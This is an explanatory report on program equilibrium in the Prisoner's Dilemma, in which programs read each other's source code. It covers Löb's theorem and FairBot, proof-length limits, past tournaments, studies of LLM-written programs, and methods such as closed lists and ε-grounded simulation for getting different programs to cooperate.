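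Let □S stand for the sentence "PA proves S", and let an arrow mean "if … then". The argument needs three standard facts:

1. If PA proves S, then PA also proves □S.
2. PA proves that if □(S → R) and □S, then □R.
3. PA proves □S → □□S.

We also assume that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. It is therefore *consistent*, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

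The logician Martin Löb published the following theorem in 1955:

> If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so would expect the condition to hold for every S. Critch uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" only if it can prove the hypothesis itself.

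To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □S → S. The diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs, provides a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → S. PA then proves each of these lines:

```
1. □L → □(□L → S)    by the choice of L and facts 1 and 2
2. □L → □□L          by fact 3
3. □L → □S           from lines 1 and 2 by fact 2
4. □L → S            from line 3 and the assumption □S → S
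5. L                 because L is equivalent to line 4
6. □L                from line 5 by fact 1
7. S                 from lines 4 and 6
```

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows if S is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then amounts to "PA is consistent". If PA proved it, PA would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Vladimir Slepnev's post *AI cooperation in practice* begins with a simple program to which Löb's theorem applies. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. The post gives the search a huge length limit, which we can ignore for now. The program returns 1, though either result might seem consistent. By following the program's instructions, PA can prove that if there is a proof that the program returns 1, then it returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore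 proves that the program returns 1, and the program finds this proof.

### Two programs that look for a proof of equivalence

From here on, let P be the following program, and write q ≡ P for "q and P make the same move against every opponent":

```
P(opponent_source):
    for proof in all_proofs_in_PA:
        if proof proves "opponent_source ≡ my_source":
            return Cooperate
```

If no such proof exists, the search never ends, which counts as defecting. So P cooperates with q if and only if PA proves q ≡ P. Let P′ be a differently written program that cooperates with q if and only if PA proves q ≡ P′.

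The following derivation, worked out here from the definitions, shows that P and P′ accept each other. Let S be the sentence P ≡ P′. PA can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose that □S, so there is a proof that P ≡ P′.
2. If P accepts some program q, there is a proof that q ≡ P. Joining it to the proof from step 1 gives a proof that q ≡ P′, so P′ accepts q too.
3. In the same way, P accepts every program that P′ accepts.
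4. P and P′ therefore make the same move against every opponent, which is S.

So PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. When P meets P′, it eventually finds a proof that P′ ≡ P, so it cooperates. P′ does the same, and each player gets 3.

The argument applies to any two programs of this kind that use PA, so with proof search they all belong to one group. In the third section, by contrast, any division of the programs into groups satisfied the rule.

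P is also safe from exploitation. If P accepts q, then PA proves q ≡ P, and since PA is sound, q behaves like P. P cooperates with its own copy, so q cooperates with P.

The new rule also handles the program V from the third section, which defects against its own copy and otherwise makes the same move as P. If PA proved V ≡ P, P would cooperate with V. But V defects against its own copy, so the proved statement would be false. PA therefore does not prove it, and P defects against V. V and P then make the same move against every program, so they are equivalent. This is not a contradiction, because a statement can be true without having a proof in PA. V cooperates with P while P defects, so V gets 0, like the altruists in the previous section.

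### A stronger theory breaks recognition

Now suppose that P′ uses a stronger set of axioms, PA+1, which consists of the axioms of PA and one more stating that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves everything that PA proves. Like PA, it is sound, because the new axiom is true. P′ now accepts q if and only if PA+1 proves q ≡ P′, while P still uses PA.

Step 2 of the derivation still works, because every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1. Step 3 fails, because a proof in PA+1 may use the additional axiom, and P cannot use that proof. A program U, constructed here, shows that this makes a difference:

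```
U(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source is a proof of "0 = 1" in PA:
        return Defect
    return run(P′, opponent_source)
```

U is a copy of P′ that changes its move on any input that contains a contradiction in PA. No such input exists, so U behaves exactly like P′. (If the game allows only programs as inputs, U can look for the contradiction in a comment.)

P′ accepts U. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that U's first condition is never met, and therefore that U ≡ P′.

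P rejects U. Suppose that PA proved U ≡ P. PA can also prove that if some text x were a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, then PA would prove every statement, including x ≡ P. In that case, P would cooperate with x and U would defect. But U ≡ P means that they make the same moves, so PA could conclude that no such x exists. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

P and P′ make different moves against U, so they are not equivalent. Both theories are sound, so neither proves that they are. P and P′ therefore reject each other, and each player gets 1:

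| | Against P | Against P′ | Against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move of P** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Move of P′** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Using PA+1 has the same effect here as improving the normalizer. P′ can recognize programs such as U, whose equivalence to P′ depends on the consistency of PA, but it no longer recognizes P or any program that P accepts.

### FairBot needs a proof of only one move

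P needs to establish how its opponent behaves against every possible program, although only the opponent's move against P affects the score. *FairBot*, which Oesterheld calls DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation"), only looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate.

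FairBots cooperate even if they use the two theories that separated P and P′. Let F be a FairBot that uses PA and F′ one that uses PA+1. Let A be the sentence "F cooperates with F′" and B the sentence "F′ cooperates with F". PA proves each of these lines:

```
1. □B → A                      F cooperates if PA proves B
2. □A → B                      a proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1
3. □(A and B) → (A and B)      from lines 1 and 2
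4. A and B                     by Löb's theorem
```

F therefore finds a proof of B, F′ finds a proof of A, and each player gets 3. PA+1 can prove things that PA can't, but this causes no problem here because both programs can use the proofs they need.

F and F′ are not behaviorally equivalent. For example, F cooperates with a program that cooperates only with the exact text of F, but F′ does not. The two FairBots still cooperate with each other, since neither requires the other to behave as it does.

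Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can use theories that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. Both theories contain PA, so the same derivation works. But a FairBot that uses the second theory is not safe, as an example derived here shows. If its opponent searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates once it finds one, the theory proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. But the search never ends, which counts as defecting, so FairBot's player gets 0.

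A FairBot with a sound theory is never exploited, because it cooperates only if its opponent does. But it also cooperates with `return Cooperate` and gets 3, when it could safely defect and get 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this its main weakness. P doesn't have this weakness, because `return Cooperate` is not equivalent to P.

Löb's theorem leads to cooperation here, even though mutual defection would also seem consistent, because FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate but not in order to defect. Duclaux and colleagues study CupodBot, a version of FairBot with the two moves exchanged. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Their proof system treats the names of the two moves symmetrically, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Exchanging the moves in both players' programs therefore exchanges the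 moves they make. Two FairBots cooperate, so two CupodBots defect, provided the length limit on their searches is large enough.

The same symmetry determines the outcome when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same length limit. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot is never exploited, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

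### Slepnev's program

In the main puzzle in Slepnev's post, program A has a different goal from both P and FairBot. It searches for a proof that *A returns the same value as its opponent, B*. If it finds one, it returns 1 (cooperate), and otherwise it returns 0. B does the same, possibly with a different proof system and limit on proof length. A only needs to prove that the two programs make the same move in this match, not that they behave alike against other opponents.

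Suppose for simplicity that there are no length limits and that both proof systems are sound and contain PA. Let S be the sentence "A and B return the same value". If PA proves S, then A and B both find the proof and return 1, so they return the same value. PA can prove this conditional, □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, so both programs cooperate. Slepnev had studied the subject for only four days, so he presented his own proof as tentative and asked readers to check it.

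One reader raised an objection about opponents that always defect. If A defects against such an opponent, the two return the same value. A might be able to prove that they do, and would then have to cooperate, which would make the proved statement false.

Slepnev replied that the argument for A's defection assumes that A's proof system is correct, which A cannot prove about its own system. With a length limit, the search is finite, so a complete record of it would prove that A defects. But any such proof must be longer than A's limit, because if A could find it, A would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that a search's failure can be provable even when the proof does not fit within the search's limit.

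### Searches that always stop

As described so far, P and FairBot may search forever for a proof, and no procedure can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Oesterheld therefore notes that the unlimited version of FairBot is not a program in the usual sense. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. They treat this as a simplification and expect versions that limit proof length to behave the same way.

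Critch's program FairBotₖ checks only proofs shorter than k characters, so it always stops. He proved that two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. If k is too small for any useful proof, they defect. The result for large k is hard to predict, because it seems that each copy would wait for the other until both reached the limit. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that none gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

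The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem with length limits. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with its own copy". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch shows that if f grows fast enough, p(k) holds for every k above some threshold, and the system proves this.

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to describe and check it. Critch expects the proof to lengthen by only a constant factor in a well-designed system. In that case, f only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of characters needed to write k. For two copies of FairBotₖ, f(k) is k itself, which grows much faster.

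The theorem also covers two programs with different texts and different limits, m and n, if they use the same proof system. Critch calls a program *fair* if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit must also increase with the length of the opponent's text, since proofs about longer programs take more space. Under these conditions, the two programs cooperate whenever m and n both exceed a certain threshold.

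By our own calculation, in a system where the overhead of checking is only a constant factor, allowing an extra 7ℓ² characters of proof length for an opponent of ℓ characters satisfies Critch's condition. Against an opponent of 1,000 characters, the program would have to consider proofs up to 7 million characters longer than its basic limit.

Programs that look for a proof of equivalence are less tolerant of different limits, as an argument derived here shows. Let Pₘ and P′ₙ be versions of P and P′ that search the same sound theory for proofs of at most m and n characters, where n is much larger than m. Suppose we add more than m characters of code that never runs to a copy of P′ₙ. P′ₙ accepts the copy because a proof that the added code makes no difference fits within its limit. Pₘ rejects the copy because any proof about it must include its text, which is longer than m characters. Pₘ and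 P′ₙ are therefore not equivalent, and since a sound theory can't prove that they are, they reject each other.

The derivation for P and P′ doesn't carry over directly to programs that limit proof length, even when their limits are equal. Step 2 joins two proofs, and the combined proof may exceed the limit although each one fits within it.

Duclaux and colleagues have checked their results on length-limited programs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation in Lean 4 for pairs of programs. Finding such a proof by trying every possible text is impractical. Slepnev guessed that his programs would need a proof of length 10,000 or so, which would mean trying about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A commenter on his post estimated that a home computer could manage a length of about 50, a worldwide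 network of computers about 100, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. Two such programs could find a reason to cooperate sooner by trying promising proofs first. But against an opponent that always defects, Slepnev's program still has to try every proof up to its length limit before it can defect.

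## What happened when people wrote such programs for tournaments?

Searching for proofs takes too long in a tournament with a time limit. Most entrants wrote simpler programs, some of which ran their opponents or looked for particular words in their opponents' text. The winners of the two tournaments described here did not compare source text.

### The 2013 LessWrong tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong, an online forum. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played every other program once, but none played a copy of itself. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

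Programs did not receive their own text and could not read files, so an entry that needed its own source had to be a quine. Mennen allowed one entry per person and forbade entrants to copy each other's code. An exact-match program therefore had no opponent to cooperate with, since it never played a copy of itself and another person's version would have matched only by accident.

Before the tournament, one participant suggested getting around this by having everyone begin their program with the same 117 characters, which would make it cooperate with any program that began the same way. Another participant objected that someone could keep those characters but cancel their effect, for example by redefining TRUE as FALSE.

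Mennen published the scores of the 21 entries in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*. The top three programs ignored their opponents' source code and moved at random. With so much randomness, a single run says little about which programs were better. Three entries that always cooperated were identical, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. One entrant, selbram, in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies*, therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and gave the mean scores:

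| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| **rpglover64** | cooperated at random, 50% of the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | cooperated at random, 50% of the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| **selbram** | copied the opponent's move if the opponent was a proper quine | 34 | 36.15 |
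| **BloodyShrimp** | copied the opponent's move unless the opponent's text changed size | 34 | 34.37 |
| **Quinn** | cooperated only with programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |

Quinn's program had the best average. Against most opponents it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score 0 instead of 1.

Selbram's program came second on average. It first checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own text exactly, then ran the opponent and copied its move. Another entrant pointed out that many quines fail such a check because the first copy they produce works like the original but has slightly different text, and only later copies are identical to one another. Selbram had expected many programs to copy their opponent's move and cooperate with one another, but in the original run selbram's program defected against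 everyone. An exact-match program would have done the same, so it would probably have scored close to selbram's 34.

BloodyShrimp was designed to exploit programs that left some of their code out of later copies of themselves. It compared the sizes of the texts that an opponent presented as its own in successive simulations, and defected if the size changed. But most of its gains came from simpler opponents that were not quines.

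### Words that triggered cooperation

The entry SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot searched its opponent's text for certain words. It cooperated with selbram's program because that program contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with `return Defect`, because that text contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". It had the lowest score in the original run, 20, and the lowest average in the other runs, 24.24.

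Another program tried to recognize copies of itself, apparently by looking for the token "LightninRoy" in their source code. Its author revealed the token after the 2013 tournament and invited future contestants to include it in their programs. During that tournament, nobody else knew the token and the program never played against a copy of itself, so it had no opponent to recognize. Now that the token is public, a program that defects can include it too.

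In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls that many entries in an earlier tournament, which he dates to about 2014, checked for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway. In Mennen's account, however, the winner ignored its opponents' code and moved at random. Oesterheld's description better fits selbram's program, which defected but received cooperation because it contained the word "quine".

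The 2013 entries would be natural opponents for Oesterheld's quining program. But in a reply to selbram, he reported that a short attempt to run the tournament had failed, perhaps because the programming language had changed since 2013.

### Testing a program with disguised copies

Before the 2013 tournament, participants also discussed whether Mennen should give each program its own text, so that nobody would have to write a quine. One participant objected that this would spoil the test mentioned in the fifth section, in which two disguised copies of an opponent X play each other to show whether X recognizes itself only by its text. Each copy could consist of X's encrypted text, a routine that decrypts it, and an instruction to run the result.

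A slightly different test gives a definite answer for deterministic programs that don't receive their own text. The following argument for it is this report's own. Y behaves like X, so X and Y make the same move against Z, and one disguised copy is therefore enough. Suppose X cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against Z. The exact copy and Z make the same move against every opponent, so X must be responding to a difference in their texts.

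The match against an exact copy is necessary because `return Defect`, which ignores its opponent's text, also defects against its disguised copies. The next table, also derived here, gives the results for some programs from earlier sections. P_M is the quining version, and its normalizer doesn't undo the disguise.

| Program X | Against an exact copy | Against a disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact-match program Q** | Cooperate | Defect |
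| **P_M** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **FairBot** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **`return Cooperate`** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **`return Defect`** | Defect | Defect |

FairBot passes because its disguised copy behaves like FairBot and so cooperates with it after finitely many steps. A record of those steps can be turned into a proof that the copy cooperates, which FairBot finds if it can search proofs of any length.

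If programs receive their own text, the test can fail even when the tester gives Y the text X in place of Y's own. Y may decide what to do by running Z with Z's own text as input. The simulated Z can then detect the alteration and may behave differently. Mennen kept his original rule after hearing this objection.

The test also misses programs that recognize each other by their moves, since encrypting the source code does not change how they play. For a later tournament with repeated games, one participant proposed a program that would play a fixed sequence of ten moves after 42 rounds and then cooperate only if its opponent had played the same sequence.

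Testing programs that act randomly takes many trials. For example, two copies of Margaret Sy's program would both cooperate in only 4% of their matches, with or without a disguise. Even a program that passes may still defect against the tester, because it could cooperate with all its disguised copies but have a special rule for the tester's text.

### The Manifold tournament

The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a tournament for JavaScript programs. According to *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, each person could enter up to three programs of at most 240 characters and keep one of them private. Each program received its own text, its opponent's text, both programs' ID numbers, and a function for running other programs. Each program had one second to choose a move.

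Every program played every program, including itself, in matches of 1 to 100 games. In each game, the two programs got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. The organizer, Isaac King, averaged the points over the games in each match. He received 62 entries and disqualified 20, many of them for syntax errors. If the remaining 42 had always cooperated, each would have scored 84.

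Filan, whose entry came third, says in the AXRP interview that many programs cooperated if they found a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this makes sense, but thinks simple text searches can be better than nothing when programs have to be short and fast.

Two of the public entries searched for such strings. Their scores, matched to them here by order of submission, were below the average of 59.5 and also below the 57.0 that `r = 0`, which always defects, scored:

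| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| `r = c.includes("r = 1") ? 1 : 0;` | 55.0 |
| `r = (c == s \|\| !c.match('Math')) ? 1 : 0;` | 48.0 |

Here `c` is the opponent's text, `s` is the program's own text, and setting `r` to 1 means cooperating. The first program searches `c` for the instruction `r = 1`. A defector can fool it by adding that instruction as a comment. The program also rejects useful partners such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first game and then copies its opponent's previous move. It defected against tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat's text didn't contain `r = 1`, and tit-for-tat defected in return from the second game on.

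The second program cooperates with its own copy and with every program that doesn't contain "Math", which JavaScript programs normally need for random moves. It therefore cooperates with `r = 0`. Its own text contains "Math" as its search term, so it would reject its own copy without the comparison `c == s`. If someone added a space to it, the old and new versions would reject each other, as two versions of an exact-match program would.

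An entrant called Multicore won with 85.5 points, the only score above 84. Multicore's program recognized a copy of itself by ID number. Against other opponents, it simulated their next three moves to see whether they would cooperate at first and then punish defection. If so, it played tit-for-tat, and otherwise it defected. In these simulations, it gave the opponent the code for tit-for-tat instead of its own, which kept two simulating programs from running each other forever.

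Some entrants used one-sided recognition on purpose. Filan realized only afterwards that the best use of three entries was to have two of them cooperate with the third and defect against everyone else. Multicore's program had four such helpers, all submitted by other people. Three came from an entrant who hoped to profit by betting on Multicore's program. The helpers recognized it by its ID number. Multicore found that helpers explained most of the difference between the top few scores, though the top five would have finished in the same order without them.

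For a second tournament, Manifold raised the limit to 300 characters and again gave programs their own text.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write programs that read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether such programs could recognize similar opponents without requiring their code to be identical. In each of ten runs, DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote two programs, which then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its instructions were to write programs that used tools such as keyword searches to judge how similar their opponents were, and cooperated if they were similar enough.

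The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But this doesn't show that they recognized each other's text, because the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and suggested tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's text and played tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round.

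Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how often two programs rejected each other, but their figures set a limit. Ten matches of 20 rounds contain 400 moves, so 85.5% cooperation leaves 58 defections. Two programs that defected against each other throughout a match would produce 40 defections, so at most one of the ten pairs can have done this. To establish mutual rejection, the researchers would also have needed to run each program against its own copy.

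In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied copying between programs. Another model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs for both players and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. A third model, GPT-4o, judged whether each new program had copied core logic from the opponent's previous one. Copying was occasional and came mostly from players instructed to cooperate where possible. The programs also relied less on reading their opponents' code after the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat.

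A model that reads code can ignore differences that would make a text comparison fail. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original programs and 84.2% after the researchers had removed the comments and replaced the names of variables, functions and classes with meaningless strings. These changes reduced accuracy much more for some weaker models when they had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen 2.5 Coder, for example, fell from 68.5% to 49.8%.

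Other researchers have models read the opponent's code while writing a program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's, and tested the method on coordination games and a food-gathering task. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a similar method in which the prompt can include the opponents' source code, but the finished program chooses its actions based on what it observes in the game. No one seems to have published a count of how often model-written programs accept their own copies but reject each other.

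## How can different programs be made to accept each other?

Players have to make their programs accept each other before submitting them, because nothing can change the result afterward. They can agree on a common text, list each other's programs as acceptable, or leave the part that differs out of the comparison. They can also replace the comparison with a check of how the opponent acts toward their own program.

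### Agreeing on one program or one normalizer

The simplest remedy is for both authors to submit the same exact-match program E. Oesterheld told Filan in the AXRP interview that this is easy if the authors can talk but hard if they write independently or at different times.

The authors don't have to trust each other. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is hard to trust, because a player who breaks it gets 4 instead of 3. But an author who promises to submit E and then submits something else gets at most 1, because the other author's E defects. If one author publishes E and is certain to submit it, the other does best by copying it and doesn't have to reply.

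The players may still disagree about which program to use. Every variant of E gives both players 3, but other programs can enforce an uneven split. In Oesterheld's example, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. The first player's program defects if the second player submits anything else. With the payoffs in the first section, the first player gets 3.4 on average and the second gets 1.8. The second player would get only 1 by refusing, so the first player has a reason to propose this program instead of E.

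The authors can also agree on a normalizer and keep their own layouts if their programs use the same normalizer code and store any self-copy in standard form, as the fourth section showed. This doesn't help an author who doesn't know about the agreement, and every improvement to the normalizer requires a new agreement.

### A closed list

Authors who want to keep their programs different can instead make each program accept both. Suppose programs A and B each cooperate only with A and B. They can't quote each other's full texts, because each would then have to be longer than the other.

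The *double recursion theorem*, which goes back to the logician Raymond Smullyan, solves this problem. Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, states it for a small language whose programs consist only of the symbols 1 and #. In the notation of the second section, it reads:

> For all computable functions f(y, z, x) and g(y, z, x), there are programs A and B such that A(x) = f(A, B, x) and B(x) = g(A, B, x) for every input x.

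The proof, worked out here, resembles the one for a single program. The parameter theorem also allows us to fix two inputs at once, so let S(p, y, z) be the program p with its first two inputs fixed at y and z. Take two programs a and b such that

```
a(y, z, x) = f(S(y, y, z), S(z, y, z), x)
b(y, z, x) = g(S(y, y, z), S(z, y, z), x).
```

Now let A be S(a, a, b) and let B be S(b, a, b). Then

```
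A(x) = a(a, b, x)                      by the parameter theorem
     = f(S(a, a, b), S(b, a, b), x)    by the definition of a
     = f(A, B, x)                      by the choice of A and B,
```

and the same steps show that B(x) = g(A, B, x).

For a closed list, f and g both return "cooperate" if x is identical to y or z, and "defect" otherwise. The texts a and b can still differ. In Python, a could be

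```
def move(opponent_source):
    pair = @
    members = [text.replace("@", repr(pair), 1) for text in pair]
    if opponent_source in members:
        return "Cooperate"
    return "Defect"
```

and b could be the same except for its last three lines:

```
    if opponent_source not in members:
        return "Defect"
    return "Cooperate"
```

To finish the programs, the authors put the texts a and b into a list and replace the first @ sign in each text with that list in quoted form. When A runs, `pair` contains a and b. A fills the gap in each to produce the full texts of A and B, then compares them with its opponent's text. B does the same. One program follows the rule "if equal, cooperate" and the other "if different, defect". The two programs with these rules in the third section rejected each other, but A and B cooperate because they have the list.

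To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose player 1 submits A. Player 2 gets 3 by submitting A or B, because A cooperates with both and both cooperate with A. If player 2 submits any other text, A defects and player 2 gets at most 1. The same holds if player 1 submits B, so all four combinations of A and B are equilibria.

The authors have to exchange the complete texts a and b beforehand. Each should also check that the other's program cooperates, because A accepts B if B is on its list, whatever B does. Neither author can gain by changing a program after the exchange, because the changed text won't be on the other program's list.

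A third program J cannot join by itself. If J cooperates with A and B, they still defect against it, so J's player gets 0. To admit J, both authors have to rewrite their programs to list all three. The new versions have new texts, so any copies of the old A and B still in use defect against them. Similar lists work for any number of programs, but each program has to store a text for every member, and all of them have to change whenever a member is added.

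An open rule might avoid these rewrites. Suppose that the authors rewrite A and B one last time, so that each also accepts any program that cooperates with both of them. J can now join by quoting their new texts, which don't contain J's, and cooperating with both. Another newcomer, J′, can join in the same way. But J and J′ also have to decide what to do when they meet each other, and the following two rules, examined here, both fail:

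- **Accept whoever accepts A, B and me.** J and J′ both accept A and B, so J should cooperate with J′ if and only if J′ cooperates with J. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit this rule, as they did for P and P′ in the third section. If J runs J′ to find out, J′ runs J, and neither reaches a move.
- **Accept whoever accepts A and B.** J and J′ now cooperate with each other, but anyone can write a program that cooperates with A and B and defects against everyone else. J accepts this program and gets 0.

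### Leaving the normalizer out of the comparison

The lenient program L in the fifth section leaves the function `normalize` out of its comparison, so anyone can exploit it by putting an endless loop in that function.

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how general this problem is in games where programs receive only partial information about each other. A player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has no equilibrium outcomes beyond those of the original game, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is then mutual defection.

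Suppose every program begins with a section that its opponent ignores, and that this section can choose the move by itself. If both programs cooperate, either player can replace the ignored section of their own program with `return Defect`. The opponent's program still cooperates, so the player who made the change gets 4 instead of 3.

Testing the ignored section doesn't solve the problem. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, observing a program's behavior on test inputs cannot reveal a change that affects only other inputs. A normalizer could pass every test and still make its program defect in the real match.

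Ignoring the normalizer is safe if players can't change it. The organizer could supply `normalize` as a built-in function and forbid programs to redefine it, so that programs use it without containing its code. This also makes upgrades easier. If the organizer replaces M with the more lenient N, no program's text changes, and programs that matched under M still match under N.

Players could also write their own normalizers and have someone they trust certify them. But certifying that each normalizer does only what its author intended isn't enough, as an example derived here shows. Suppose L_N is the version of L that also renames variables, and r is a copy of the original L whose `move` function uses the name `other_source` instead of `opponent_source`. L_N accepts r because it ignores variable names, but r's normalizer keeps them, so r finds a difference and defects. L_N's player then gets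 0, even though neither author intended any harm.

The certifier therefore has to guarantee that all approved normalizers give the same results. An author could then use a faster normalizer and stay compatible with the old version. A more lenient normalizer would still be safe only if everyone switched together.

An outsider could also do the whole comparison. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), programs receive a single number that measures how different they are instead of each other's source code. A mediator, for example, could provide this number. In one of the paper's examples, which uses the same payoffs as the first section, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the reported difference is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately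 for each player.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs cooperate because the reported difference never exceeds 1. These choices form an equilibrium. By our calculation, if player 2 chooses 0.9 instead, player 1's program cooperates 90% of the time and player 2's 80% of the time. Expected payoffs fall from 3 to 2.9 for player 2 and to 2.5 for player 1. A small difference between the programs therefore reduces cooperation only slightly, whereas two exact-match programs defect if one contains an extra space.

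The players no longer need matching normalizers, but they depend on the mediator and on how it measures difference. For instance, if the measure gives the same number for every pair of programs, the game has only its original equilibria.

### Asking how the opponent acts toward me

All these remedies still use some measure of sameness. FairBot does without one by looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. A program can also run its opponent to find out, provided that something stops the two from running each other forever. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, called Grounded here, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the opponent's simulated move:

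```
Grounded(opponent_source):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

When Grounded meets its own copy, each run either cooperates at once or starts another run. The chain ends with probability 1 and, for ε = 0.01, contains 99 simulated runs on average. The last run returns Cooperate and all the others copy it, so the two programs always cooperate. In the third section, a referee who cut off a chain of simulations decided the result by supplying the missing move. Grounded always supplies Cooperate as that move itself.

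Grounded uses only the opponent's move, so changes to the layout of the opponent's code don't affect it. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a general advantage of simulation-based programs, which treat two programs alike if they act alike. Two versions of Grounded can accept each other even if their values of ε differ.

But ε must not be too large, as a short calculation shows. In this game, a player gets 3 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. Suppose that an opponent defects against Grounded with probability d. Grounded copies a defection with probability (1 − ε)d, so the opponent can expect

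```
3(1 − (1 − ε)d) + d = 3 − (2 − 3ε)d.
```

If ε is less than 2/3, the opponent does best by never defecting. Above 2/3, Grounded cooperates so often regardless of its opponent that the opponent does better by defecting. Against `return Defect`, even a small ε lowers the expected payoff of Grounded's player from 1 to 1 − ε.

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that Grounded is compatible with three programs that search for proofs:

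| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Grounded** | with probability ε, and otherwise if the simulated opponent cooperates |
| **FairBot** | if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it |
| **CIMCIC** | if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it if it cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against `return Defect` with probability at least θ |

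CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". By Oesterheld's theorem, if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of the four programs, including two copies of the same one, cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium.

The proof is easiest for CIMCIC and Grounded. If CIMCIC cooperates with Grounded, then Grounded cooperates too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies CIMCIC's move. PA can prove this from Grounded's instructions, so CIMCIC finds a proof and cooperates, and Grounded then cooperates too. For FairBot and Grounded, the proof also needs Löb's theorem. Oesterheld says these programs are compatible with Grounded because playing against it is essentially like playing against a copy of oneself.

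The exact-match program E is incompatible with all four, although Grounded still cooperates with it with probability ε. Checking how the opponent acts toward one's own program therefore doesn't help if the opponent requires an exact match.

A program can still keep a test of sameness as a shortcut. In the interview, Filan suggests a version of Grounded that accepts its own copy at once and runs other opponents as before. Similarly, if P_M and P_N followed Grounded's rule instead of defecting when the standard forms differed, they would cooperate with each other, and each would still accept its own copy without simulating it.

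Programmers don't have to agree on a text or even a method, but their programs must be able to analyze or run each other. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas Grounded only has to run the network.

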